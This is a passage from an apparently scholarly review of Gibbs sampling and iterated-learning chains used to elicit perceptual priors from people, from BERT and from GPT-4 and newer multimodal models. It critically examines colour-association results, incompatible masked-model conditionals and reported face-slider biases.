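These results are strong evidence that sliders work better in short experiments, but they don't show where the binary chains would have settled with more trials. Thirty binary choices provide at most 30 bits of information, and picking out one colour takes about 22, so some of the misplaced peaks may reflect the random starting colours. By contrast, thirty slider answers set each of the three colour dimensions ten times. The human colours later served as a comparison for GPT-4.

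### Voices, chords and faces

The other three studies used stimuli that are harder to describe in words. In the first, participants adjusted seven features of recorded sentences, including speed and pitch, to make the speaker sound angry, happy or sad. On a four-point scale, new listeners rated the adjusted recordings 0.9 points higher for the intended emotion than for the other two.

In the second study, participants made three-note chords as pleasant as possible by adjusting the intervals between the notes. The slider could stop anywhere, but the answers from 50 chains clustered at whole numbers of semitones, as in standard Western tuning. The chains kept moving between pleasant chords, so people's choices were still noisy enough for sampling.

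The face study attached sliders to ten directions of variation in StyleGAN, a neural network that generates photographs of faces, and averaged five answers per step. A single pass through the ten dimensions produced faces that new participants considered good matches for most of the adjectives, such as "serious" and "fun", although "trustworthy" was difficult.

The faces also reflect StyleGAN's training photographs. Harrison and colleagues found that men in these images were more likely than women to wear glasses and formal clothes, both of which raters associated with intelligence. A chain for "intelligent" could therefore drift towards male faces even if participants had no preference for men.

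GSP replaces the binary choice with a slider and varies only one dimension per trial. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested language models that can read images. The models tended to move a slider back and forth in ever smaller steps, so Cherep and colleagues went back to a binary choice, between two images that differed in only one dimension.

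### One person's chain or many people's

In a *within-participant* chain, one person supplies every answer, and the samples describe that person. In an *across-participant* chain, a different person answers at each step, so memory of the chain's earlier states can't influence anyone's answer. The colour, chord and face studies all used across-participant chains.

Harrison and colleagues ran the voice study both ways. The recovered voices had broadly similar average features and listener ratings in the two versions. Memory therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, and people probably had similar ideas of how the three emotions sound.

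A pooled chain is harder to interpret when people have different ideas. Harrison and colleagues' theory treats disagreement between people as another source of noise. A wide distribution for "lavender" could mean that everyone accepts many shades, or that each person accepts only a few and people disagree about which.

A pooled chain can produce combinations that nobody has in mind. Suppose half of the participants think apples are dark red, and the other half think they are light green. Each participant sets the slider to match their own idea, whatever the other dimension shows. Since a new person answers each time, the hue and the lightness come from different people. The chain spends a quarter of its time at each of the four combinations, so half of its samples are light red or dark green.

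The same mixing can hide relationships between dimensions. Van Geert and Jacoby (2024), in *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations*, had 98 people adjust the colour, shape and size of the elements in a pattern to make it ordered, complex, pleasant or interesting. Interactions between the three dimensions accounted for less than 2% of the entropy, a measure of spread, in the pooled distributions. People may judge colour, shape and size separately, but the same result could occur if each person had a favourite combination and the combinations differed. Correlations between random halves of the data averaged from 0.79 for "pleasant" to 0.90 for "ordered", which is good evidence that the group's result is repeatable but doesn't show that any individual shares it.

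A pooled chain also doesn't necessarily give everyone equal influence. For example, one participant might always answer "dark" and "red", while another considers dark red and light green apples equally likely and completes whichever one the chain is showing. If each step goes to one of them at random, the chain eventually reaches dark red and never leaves, even though averaging the two people's distributions would give light green a probability of one quarter.

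In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *iterated learning*, a method in which one person's answer becomes evidence for the next. They gave Australians and Americans a random tip from a supposedly well-informed friend about who would win the 2016 Australian election, then asked for their own prediction. The Americans usually followed the tip, while most Australians named Malcolm Turnbull whatever the tip was. When the researchers used these answers to simulate chains containing both groups, Turnbull became the most common answer even when only 10% to 20% of the people were Australian.

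Running separate chains for different groups avoids some of these problems. When Harrison and colleagues asked people to create the face they would most like to date, they put men and women in separate chains, and each group mostly produced faces of the opposite gender. This works only if the researcher knows beforehand which differences between people matter. Within-participant chains don't require that knowledge, but each person must give enough answers to complete a chain alone.

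## BERT rebuilding sentences one word at a time

Pooling answers from people with different ideas can produce combinations that nobody has in mind, and a single language model can cause a similar problem if its answers about different parts of a sentence don't fit together. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) had to deal with this problem in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, an early attempt to use a language model as the responder. They used BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words. The version they used has 110 million parameters and can't hold a conversation, but newer models can also give answers that don't fit together.

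### From Telephone to masked words

In the game of Telephone, each player repeats to the next what they think they heard. Psychologists call this *serial reproduction*. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) reports a web version played with spoken sentences. It uses an example to explain why the changes players make to the sentences reveal what they expect to hear. Someone hears "I bought a bear at the farmers' market", but the word might have been "pear". The sound fits "bear" slightly better, with a likelihood of 1 compared with 0.8 for "pear". Before hearing the word, the listener gives "bear" a probability of 0.1 and "pear" 0.9. Bayes' rule then gives "pear" a probability of (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.88. If players share the same expectations and draw their interpretations from probabilities like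 these, a long enough chain converges to their *prior*, the distribution they hold before hearing anything.

With BERT, masking a token serves as the noise. The program hides one token of a sentence, BERT computes a probability for every token that could fill the gap, and the program draws a replacement from those probabilities. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". Each replacement is a Gibbs step over positions in the sentence instead of dimensions of a colour. The chain settles on a distribution over sentences, which Yamakoshi and colleagues call BERT's prior.

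### Conditionals that fit no joint distribution

Gibbs sampling works if the predictions for all the positions are *compatible conditionals*, meaning that one joint distribution could produce them all. A model that writes from left to right always defines a joint distribution, because the probability of a sentence is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. BERT learns to predict each masked word separately, and its training doesn't require these predictions to be compatible.

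In *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, Young, Chen and You (2023) count free parameters to show how much room a model's conditional distributions have to disagree with one another. For sentences of L tokens from a vocabulary of V, a joint distribution has V^L − 1 free parameters, while the conditionals for one masked token at a time have L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). With two positions and two possible words in each, the conditionals have four and the joint distribution has three. For 11-token sentences and a large vocabulary, the conditionals have almost eleven times as many as the joint distribution.

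Suppose a two-word sentence starts with "dogs" or "cats" and ends with "bark" or "purr". When a model fills in the verb, it gives "bark" a probability of 0.9 after "dogs" and "purr" a probability of 0.9 after "cats". When it fills in the noun, it gives each noun a probability of 0.5, whatever the verb is. No joint distribution is consistent with both sets of probabilities, because the first makes the two words dependent and the second makes them independent.

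The program could refill the noun, then the verb, and record the sentence after each pair of updates. The verb would then match the noun 90% of the time. If the program refilled the verb first, the noun would change last and be chosen at random with even odds, so the two would match only 50% of the time.

| Updating order | dogs bark | cats purr | dogs purr | cats bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, then verb | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
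| Verb, then noun | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random choice each time | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Definition and Basic Properties*, gave a similar example for *dependency networks*, their name for models assembled from separately learned conditionals. They also proved that, when every conditional probability is positive, a chain that updates the variables in any fixed order converges to a unique stationary distribution from any starting point. That distribution depends on the order, but R̂ would not reveal the problem because the chain does converge.

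### Choosing the word at random

Yamakoshi and colleagues chose a random position before every replacement, so they did not have to pick an order. They took this approach from *Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (Bengio, Thibodeau-Laufer and colleagues, 2013). With random selection, every step follows the same transition probabilities. If the chain can also reach every sentence, it has one stationary distribution, even when the conditionals are incompatible.

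In the example, the random chain produces a matching noun and verb 70% of the time, halfway between the two fixed orders. This agrees with neither set of the model's answers, since "bark" follows "dogs" 70% of the time instead of 90%, and "dogs" precedes "bark" 70% of the time instead of 50%. The result also depends on how often the program picks each position, which the researcher chooses. Giving every position an equal chance is a sensible convention, but if the program refilled the noun three times out of four, the words would match 60% of the time.

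Bengio and colleagues also showed when the chain recovers the distribution of the training text. The learned conditionals must be *consistent estimators*, meaning that they approach the true conditionals as the training data grow. The stationary distribution then approaches the true joint distribution. Yamakoshi and colleagues argue that BERT's training objective meets this condition. This describes the limit that ever larger and better-trained models would approach, but not how far a particular BERT is from that limit.

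Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, proved a bound that applies to imperfect models. They measure the error in a set of conditionals as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With random selection, the recovered distribution's conditionals have an average error no larger than the model's own. If real nouns and verbs matched 90% of the time, the example model's average error would be 0.18 and the recovered distribution's would be 0.12.

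However, two distributions can have nearly the same conditionals and still give very different probabilities to whole sentences. If no series of plausible one-word changes connects two sentences, BERT's single-word predictions contain almost no information about which sentence is more common.

### Running the chains

This kind of isolation also caused chains to get stuck in practice. Once a chain had produced "Papua New Guinea", it was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two stayed in place. Some chains kept the same sentence for 5,000 epochs, where an epoch is as many single-token updates as the sentence has tokens. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore had the program replace the whole sentence with masks and start again with a probability of 0.001 per epoch.

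They ran bert-base-uncased, a standard version of the model that ignores capitalization, on sentences of 11 tokens. They discarded the first 1,000 epochs as burn-in and then kept one sentence every 500 epochs until they had 5,000. The chain restarts about once every 1,000 epochs, which alters the recovered distribution unless the chain usually settles much sooner. A test on 21-token sentences suggests that it does, since chains that started from probable and improbable sentences soon reached similar scores.

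For comparison, the researchers collected another 5,000 sentences with a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that other researchers had proposed. This sampler takes BERT's replacements as candidates and accepts or rejects each one using a score for the whole sentence. The score is the sum of the log probabilities that BERT gives each token when the others are visible. This score defines the sampler's target distribution, which is different from that of the random-order chain. The comparison therefore shows which distribution is more like the training text, but not which is closer to what BERT represents.

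### Comparison with the training text

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so Yamakoshi and colleagues compared the samples with sentences of the same length from both. They ranked words by frequency in each set. The ranks from the random-order chain correlated at 0.75 with the corpus ranks, compared with 0.48 for the Metropolis-Hastings sampler. Much of the disagreement involved rare words, whose frequencies are hard to estimate from 5,000 short sentences. Among words that occurred more than ten times, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.65.

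The grammar was also close to that of the corpus, with some consistent differences. The random-order chain produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. It overused compound nouns and appositives, such as "my brother" in "Bill, my brother, visited town". Grammatically related words tended to be a little closer together than in the corpus, which suggests simpler sentences. The chain sometimes combined word pieces into scientific-looking terms that don't exist, such as "pyranolamines".

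To test whether people would notice such differences, the researchers asked 1,016 fluent English speakers to rate 4,040 sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). The table shows the average ratings implied by their regression.

| Source | 11 tokens | 21 tokens | 37 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 78 | 73 | 74 |
| BERT, random-order chain | 67 | 57 | 53 |
| BERT, Metropolis-Hastings | 53 | 35 | 26 |

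Two older kinds of language model did worse, but they are weak competitors, and the researchers tested them only on short sentences. An LSTM, a neural network that reads one word at a time, scored about 40, and the researchers had to supply its first word. A model based on counts of five-word sequences scored about 14.

The longer sentences gave BERT more opportunities to contradict itself, as in "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters." Another sample, "Voices rapped on the incremental door," is grammatical but makes no sense. Chains that started from Wikipedia sentences received lower naturalness ratings as BERT's replacements accumulated during burn-in. A regression on grammatical features, length and BERT's own score explained only 21% of the variance in the ratings.

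The results show that BERT's one-word answers contain a lot of information about whole sentences. They are weaker evidence that the samples represent BERT's prior, because there is no independent record of that prior to compare the samples with. The shortage of verbs might be something BERT learned, or it might come from how the chain reconciles incompatible answers. Yamakoshi and colleagues cite earlier work on dependency networks that found the incompatibility negligible in practice, especially with large datasets, but two studies published the year after their paper found that it was not negligible in masked language models.

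### How incompatible the answers are

Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, computed joint distributions directly, without a chain. This is feasible only for two missing words at a time, and even then each example required more than 28,000 runs of BERT. They tried several ways of combining BERT's predictions on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, with two words masked in each example.

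One was a formula that recovers the joint distribution exactly if the conditionals are compatible. The distribution it produced had conditionals clearly different from BERT's, which is evidence that BERT's are incompatible. Another method, which Arnold and Gokhale developed in 1998, searches for the joint distribution whose conditionals are closest to the ones supplied. The researchers judged each result by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain. Lower perplexity is better. For adjacent words in one of the datasets, with the smaller BERT, the formula had a perplexity of 589, compared with 75 for treating the two words as independent and 22 for the Arnold–Gokhale method.

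The Arnold–Gokhale distribution sometimes predicted a single missing word better than BERT did, so forcing BERT's answers to agree with each other can correct some of their errors. On the second dataset, however, doing so usually made the single-word predictions slightly worse.

One of their examples shows the disagreement. In "The ___ ___ at the casino", BERT gives "is" a probability of about 0.02 after "man", and "was" about 0.33. It gives "man" a probability of about 0.00002 before "is" and 0.03 before "was". For these four numbers to come from one joint distribution, "is" would have to be about 90 times as probable as "was" overall, yet only a sixteenth as probable after "man". Other nouns could make up the difference in principle, but it is hard to think of any that would.

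Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT, on groups of four word pairs such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight conditional probabilities link the words in each group, and if they are compatible, any seven determine the eighth. Across 7,431 groups, RoBERTa's probability typically differed from the calculated one by a factor of a little over two. They also tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that can fill in longer gaps. Two ways of masking the same multiple-choice question led to different answers 14% of the time on average.

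### What later work made of the problem

Statisticians face the same incompatibility when they fill in missing survey data one variable at a time. Gelman, in *Iterative imputation and incoherent Gibbs sampling*, doubts that it is "any sort of practical problem", partly because conditionals estimated from the same data should roughly agree. That is reasonable for a few regressions on one survey, but RoBERTa's answers typically differ by a factor of two, which is harder to dismiss.

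Other researchers accept the compromise and try to describe it. *Optimal compromise between incompatible conditional probability distributions* (2017) offers a theoretical justification for treating the random-order distribution as the best compromise when that distribution is unique. The Arnold–Gokhale distribution is a compromise by a different standard. Both give 70% in the dogs and cats example, but they may differ in other cases.

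The question of order arises again with masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masks and can do so in any order. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, report that text quality depends heavily on the order, and they train a model to learn a good one. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that a perfectly trained masked diffusion model would give the same distribution in every order. Kim attributes incompatibility to the limits of real models, such as finite size and incomplete training, and proposes measuring it by comparing the probabilities of the same words when the model fills them in two different orders.

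In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) cite the BERT chains as part of their motivation for running similar chains on models that write from left to right. They also randomly choose which variable to update, and warn that cycling through the variables in a fixed order may lead to a different distribution.

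## GPT-4 and the colours of six objects

GPT-4 can follow instructions, whereas BERT could only fill gaps in sentences, so Zhu and colleagues could give GPT-4 nearly the same tasks that people had done. They used six of the eight words from Harrison and colleagues' colour experiment: chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. GPT-4 read and wrote colours as codes rather than seeing them. For example, [0, 75, 50] means hue 0, saturation 75 and lightness 50, which is a strong red.

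### Four ways to ask

In each prompt, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a participant in a colour task and specified the form of the answer. They compared four methods, two of which are static, meaning that earlier answers don't affect later questions.

The simplest method is *direct prompting*, which asks GPT-4 for a colour code that matches a strawberry. Asking many times produces a collection of codes. In *direct sampling*, the computer picks a colour at random from the whole colour space and asks GPT-4 whether it matches a strawberry. The researchers keep the colours that get a yes.

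Every colour is equally likely to be proposed, so the kept colours occur in proportion to the probability that GPT-4 says yes. Zhu and colleagues treat this as the probability of the colour given the object, but the two can differ. If GPT-4 says yes to every plausible strawberry red, an unusual red is kept as often as a typical one. The method is also sensitive to mistakes. If strawberry colours fill 1% of the space, and GPT-4 accepts all of them and 1% of the rest, about half of the kept colours are wrong. Zhu and colleagues mention research suggesting that language models lean towards answering yes.

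The other two methods are adaptive, because each question depends on the last answer. In the MCMC version, GPT-4 must choose which of two codes, labelled A and B, better matches a strawberry. In the Gibbs version, the word "unknown" replaces one of the three numbers in a code, and GPT-4 must supply an integer to complete it, much as people completed a colour with a slider.

### Two strawberry chains

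In Zhu and colleagues' illustration of the MCMC method, GPT-4 first chooses [12, 71, 56], an orange-red, over [11, 99, 30], a dark rust colour. The computer then makes a small random change to the winner and offers [7, 78, 53]. GPT-4 chooses the new colour, and on the next trial it chooses [2, 70, 51] over that one. The hue has moved from 12 to 7 to 2, which is almost pure red.

One or two more steps like these would take the hue below 0, where the scale wraps round to 360. Harrison and colleagues let their proposals wrap round. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they handled proposals that crossed this boundary, although reds lie on both sides of it.

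The Gibbs illustration starts with a purple whose lightness is missing, [270, 50, unknown]. GPT-4 answers 50. The computer then hides the hue, and GPT-4 answers 0, which turns the purple into a dull red. Finally, the computer hides the saturation, and GPT-4 answers 75. After three answers, the chain has reached [0, 75, 50], the same code as in the illustration of direct prompting. An MCMC chain starting from the same purple would need more than a dozen steps in the right direction, or one lucky jump.

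### Settings and convergence

Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and ran every method for 500 iterations. They ran direct sampling, MCMC and Gibbs four times each from new starting points, totalling 2,000 iterations per object. In the MCMC chains, 90% of proposals came from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current colour, with a variance of 30 in each dimension. The other 10% were random colours from anywhere in the space. They randomised which colour was option A.

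A variance of 30 is a standard deviation of about 5.5, less than a fifth of the 30 that Harrison and colleagues used with people. They also tried standard deviations from 10 to 50, and at 10 the chains often failed to reach the right kind of colour within 30 steps. GPT-4's chains were much longer and included random jumps, but 500 steps contain only about 50 jumps. If strawberry colours fill 1% of the space, there is about a 60% chance that none of those jumps lands on one.

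By the usual R̂ threshold of 1.1, the Gibbs chains typically converged within about 10 iterations, and the MCMC chains were the slowest. People's chains had shown the same order, probably because a single Gibbs answer can move a chain a long way. However, chains also agree quickly if GPT-4 gives almost the same number every time and they stop at a peak. R̂ doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asking GPT-4 the same Gibbs question a hundred times and measuring the spread of its answers would help to do so.

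### Distances from the human colours

To compare GPT-4's colours with people's, Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 18 bands of hue, 10 of saturation and 10 of lightness, which makes 1,800 cells. They estimated the share of each distribution in every cell and calculated a Hellinger distance. Their formula, which is for the squared distance, is

H² = ½ Σ (√p − √q)² = 1 − Σ √(pq),

where p and q are the human and GPT-4 shares of a cell and the sum runs over all the cells. A value of 0 means identical distributions, and 1 means that no cell contains colours from both. If each distribution is spread evenly over the same number of cells, then 1 − H² is the fraction of cells they share, so a distance of 0.81 corresponds to an overlap of 19%.

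They also measured the distance between the modes, the mode being the most common colour in each distribution. The table shows this distance in brackets. The last row is a plain average of the six objects.

| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | MCMC | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
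| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
| Grass | 1.00 (6.3) | 0.99 (5.9) | 0.98 (5.5) | 0.99 (6.5) |
| Eggshell | 0.98 (3.7) | 1.00 (4.9) | 0.96 (5.7) | 0.87 (3.6) |
| Lavender | 1.00 (5.4) | 0.87 (3.8) | 0.81 (5.8) | 0.97 (3.6) |
| Average | 0.96 (7.2) | 0.96 (5.0) | 0.91 (4.8) | 0.95 (6.6) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive methods "significantly surpass" the static ones, but they don't report a significance test, and the table supports an advantage for MCMC, not for adaptive methods in general. MCMC did best on average. Gibbs sampling is also adaptive, but its distributions were hardly closer to the human ones than those from direct sampling, and its modes were further from the human modes.

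The results are mixed even for MCMC. It had the smallest distributional distance for four of the six objects, but for grass it beat two of the other methods by only 0.01. Direct prompting did best for strawberry, and Gibbs sampling did best for eggshell. MCMC's modes for eggshell and lavender were further from the human modes than any other method's. Its distributional distances ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, so on this measure its colours overlapped very little with people's.

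The comparison between MCMC and direct sampling is more consistent, with MCMC having the smaller distributional distance for five objects and tying for the sixth. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how many colours GPT-4 said yes to. If the 500 iterations were 500 questions and GPT-4 said yes to 5% of the colours, each run of direct sampling produced only 25 colours. Small samples increase the Hellinger distance even when a method works perfectly, so part of MCMC's lead could come from its larger sample.

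Direct prompting could have done well on strawberry without producing varied answers. If GPT-4 named the same code every time, its whole distribution would sit in one cell, and the distance would be 1 − √p, where p is the human share of that cell. A share of 4% is enough for a distance of 0.80, the best result for any object or method in the table. Zhu and colleagues don't report how varied the codes were.

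### The sampling floor

Two samples from the same distribution don't match exactly, and with 1,800 cells the mismatch can be very large. If 500 colours are drawn uniformly at random from all the cells, about three quarters of the cells stay empty. A second sample of 500 mostly lands in different cells, and the expected squared Hellinger distance is about 0.76. If both samples are spread over only 100 cells, each cell gets about five colours from each sample, and the expected distance drops to about 0.06.

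The human sample had at most 150 averaged colours, from Harrison and colleagues' five short chains per word. Comparing 150 colours with 500 raises the floor to 0.86 for 1,800 cells and 0.17 for 100. These figures assume independent draws, but neighbouring steps in a chain resemble each other, which usually raises the floor further.

How much of the reported distance this explains depends on the object. The colours people give for lemon are probably all yellow and fairly bright, and might fill 30 cells. The floor would then be about 0.04 for independent draws, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce MCMC's distance of 0.95 for lemon. Eggshell and chocolate are harder to judge. Harrison and colleagues point out that people can't see differences in hue in very light or very dark colours, so their answers may scatter over many bands of hue. If so, the floor is higher, and some of the measured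 distance comes from differences that nobody can see.

Strawberry has another problem, because hue is circular. Hues of 1 and 359 look almost the same, but they fall in the first and last bands of the grid. If people settled on 355 and GPT-4 on 0, the two distributions would share no cells, even though both would be centred on almost the same red.

The mode distances are ambiguous too, since Zhu and colleagues don't give the units. A distance of 3.6 would be barely noticeable on the original colour scales, but 3.6 cells could mean 72 degrees of hue, more than the gap between red and yellow.

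Comparing two halves of the human colours on the same grid would have shown how small a distance to expect from a perfect match. Without that comparison, the ranking of the methods is easier to interpret than the distances.

### Five answers or ten

Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the human chains that used averaged slider answers, and they say each step averaged five people's answers. Harrison and colleagues say ten, in both their main text and their table of experiments, though they did average five in the face study. The two papers also give different limits on the number of trials per person, 20 in one and 40 in the other. Zhu and colleagues borrowed the data, so they most likely made a mistake in describing it.

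Averaging more answers narrows the human distribution further. Suppose people's idea of lavender is a Gaussian distribution over the three colour dimensions, and GPT-4 has the same distribution and samples from it perfectly. Even with unlimited samples and no grid, the squared Hellinger distance between the narrowed human distribution and GPT-4's would be 0.36 with averages of five answers and 0.56 with averages of ten.

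So even if GPT-4 had matched people perfectly, the distance would still have been large. Zhu and colleagues chose the averaged chains because they had worked best with people, but that result came mainly from ratings that favour typical colours. The single-answer chains would have been a fairer reference for the spread of a distribution.

The sharpened reference makes it more surprising that MCMC came closer to people than Gibbs sampling did, since the human colours came from Gibbs sampling. The result with people was also the reverse. However, human chains had only 30 steps and GPT-4's had 500, which gave MCMC, the slower method, time to catch up. GPT-4's numerical answers may also have been too uniform. All three answers in the illustration, 50, 0 and 75, are multiples of 25, and a preference for round numbers would concentrate probability in a few cells. Publishing the individual answers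 would show whether GPT-4 had this preference.

### Close to people or faithful to GPT-4

The distances in the table measure how closely GPT-4's colours match the human ones, not how accurately a method recovers what GPT-4 associates with a word. If GPT-4 associated "eggshell" with the pale blue of a robin's egg, a faithful method would return pale blue, and its distance from the human data would be close to 1. An unfaithful method could get a smaller distance by accident. For example, if GPT-4's real distribution were broader than the sharpened human one, overly decisive choices would narrow the result and bring it closer to the human data.

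Zhu and colleagues knew the true distribution in the farm-fish experiment, but they had no independent record of GPT-4's distribution in the colour study. The colour results therefore can't show which method was most faithful. Zhu and colleagues do say that the adaptive methods depend heavily on how well their assumptions match GPT-4's actual answers.

To test sampling against a known answer, Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for random numbers from a uniform distribution over the whole numbers 0 to 99 and from a standard Gaussian. When they requested one number at a time, the results were badly skewed. Long lists had a better overall spread, but the numbers in a list depended on one another. A Gibbs chain that repeatedly redrew some of a set of 16 numbers was more accurate than the separate requests, and its numbers were less dependent than those in the lists.

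This is direct evidence that a chain can correct some errors that a model makes when it answers in one go. But the instruction-tuned version of Llama had biases that carried over into the Gibbs results. The test was also easier to define than the colour task, because its prompt named the correct distribution. A prompt can't do that for strawberry colours when the aim is to find the distribution GPT-4 represents.

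Another option is to check the recovered distribution against the model's own later choices, which needs no human data. Cherep and colleagues did this with models that can read images. They estimated a distribution from part of a chain and used it to predict which of two images the model would choose in the rest. They also predicted the choices in one chain from the other chains. These checks are useful for testing whether a model's choices are consistent, but each prediction depends only on which image has the higher estimated probability. The check can therefore pass even if the choices are far too decisive and the recovered distribution is far too narrow.

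### Asking directly

Zhu and colleagues' static methods were fairly weak baselines. In direct prompting, they asked GPT-4 for one good colour, so always naming the best one would satisfy the prompt. In direct sampling, they asked for a yes or no, which doesn't distinguish a good match from a passable one. They didn't try asking GPT-4 to rate colours.

In *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) gave GPT-4 the codes of 71 colours chosen to cover the range people can see, and asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each colour went with a concept. The 70 concepts ranged from lemon and strawberry to justice and speed. They asked for one rating per pair at temperature 0, which took 4,970 questions, or 71 per concept. Zhu and colleagues asked at least 500 questions per object for each method.

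GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the average human ratings, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 for individual concepts. Mukherjee and colleagues also split the people into two halves, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.93. GPT-4's ratings were therefore much like people's, but clearly less so than one group of people's ratings were like another's. The colour chains have no such benchmark, and correlations can't be compared with Hellinger distances, so we can't tell whether ratings or chains came closer to people. But rating a fixed set of colours is practical because colour has only three dimensions. The case for chains is stronger when there are too many dimensions to cover with a fixed set.

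Chains and direct questions can also produce different answers from the same model. *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024), a blog post, describes a small test on how long a cake takes to bake. In the chain, GPT-4o estimated the total baking time from the time already elapsed, and its estimate determined the next elapsed time. The final answers of 100 chains clustered at 30, 45 and 60 minutes. When the blogger asked for a total without mentioning any elapsed time, the answers had a quite different distribution, which stayed the same with 1,200 questions. GPT-4-turbo, an earlier model, gave a different result from GPT-4o in the same kind of chain. The test does not establish which distribution was right.

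In a larger comparison, Cherep and colleagues ran chains on pictures from an image generator with ten sliders, such as one that adds glasses to a face. For the direct methods, they moved one slider at a time and asked a model either to rate each picture from 1 to 10 or to choose between two pictures. Both direct methods gave distributions closer to uniform than the chains did. The results of the two approaches differed more for concepts where the sliders were more strongly correlated in the chains (ρ = 0.63), which supports the idea that chains can reveal preferences for combinations of slider settings that can't be found by varying one slider at a time.

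Some of the flatness comes from how Cherep and colleagues turned the answers into distributions, though. They used the ratings as weights, so a perfect picture could count for at most ten times as much as a terrible one. In the version with pairs, they assumed that a model's preference rises or falls steadily along a slider, which rules out a peak in the middle. They also warn that a more concentrated distribution may still be wrong.

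### Newer models and real colours

The same study comes closest to repeating the colour experiment on a newer model. Cherep and colleagues used all eight of Harrison and colleagues' words and showed Qwen3-VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, pairs of plain coloured tiles that differed in one dimension. Ten chains of 2,000 trials ended up in the right region for every word, such as yellow for lemon, light purple for lavender and dark reddish brown for chocolate.

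This shows that binary choices can steer a chain to sensible colours when the model sees the colours instead of reading their codes. It doesn't test Zhu and colleagues' main claim, because Cherep and colleagues used only one method and one model and didn't calculate a distance from the human data. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all four methods on a model from 2025 or 2026.

Cherep and colleagues used harder concepts and four models in their main experiments: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. Convergence differed greatly between the models. For art images, the median R̂ was 1.03 for Claude and 1.06 for GPT-5.4, but about 1.6 for Gemini and Qwen, which accepted only 7% or 8% of proposals. The researchers suggest that Gemini and Qwen may have more decisive preferences, so that a random change seldom improves the picture.

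They also tried small Gaussian steps like those in the GPT-4 study, without the occasional long jumps. The computer adjusted the step size to aim for an acceptance rate of 27%, but acceptance stayed between 5% and 15% at every step size, and the median R̂ often exceeded 1.5. Even small changes to a picture often led to a clear rejection. Settings that worked for GPT-4 with colour codes may therefore fail on newer models with richer images.

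Glasses were the feature most strongly linked to "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious" faces, and a smile was the feature most strongly linked to "fun" and "trustworthy" ones. More troublingly, Cherep and colleagues report that all four models leaned away from a slider labelled "East Asian" when choosing attractive, trustworthy, intelligent or hardworking faces. Direct questions might not reveal this kind of bias, which is a good reason to study models' choices instead.

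The evidence for this bias is weaker than the agreement between the models suggests. In the face experiments, R̂ exceeded 1.1 for 49% of the slider results with GPT-5.4 and for 62% to 90% with the other three. An automatic process also chose the slider labels, and its next candidates for the "East Asian" slider were "bloodshot eyes" and "freckled skin". If the slider also changes those features, the models may have been reacting to them.

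## GPT-4's expectations about lifespans, causes and future events

The colour chains estimated what GPT-4 associates with a word. Iterated learning estimates a responder's prior, using each answer to generate the evidence for the next question. A sensible prediction of how long a 51-year-old man will live, for example, combines his age with a prior over how long men live.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used this method on GPT-4. In the paper's illustration, the first question is what age a random 20-year-old man might reach, and GPT-4 answers 65. The computer draws a whole number between 1 and 65, gets 51, and asks about a 51-year-old. GPT-4 answers 78. The next draw, between 1 and 78, is 32, and GPT-4 answers 89. After enough rounds, the answers should be a sample from GPT-4's prior over lifespans, whatever age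 the chain started with.

### Why the answers converge to the prior

Researchers first used iterated learning to model how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data d, chooses a hypothesis h about what produced it, and uses h to produce data for the next learner. In the lifespan chain, h is a lifespan, d is a current age, and the computer produces the data instead of the learner.

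The rule for drawing data from a hypothesis, p(d | h), is the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior p(h) to give the *posterior*, which is the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d).

The responder has to draw its answer at random from the posterior. This is the same probability matching that the two-option chains require.

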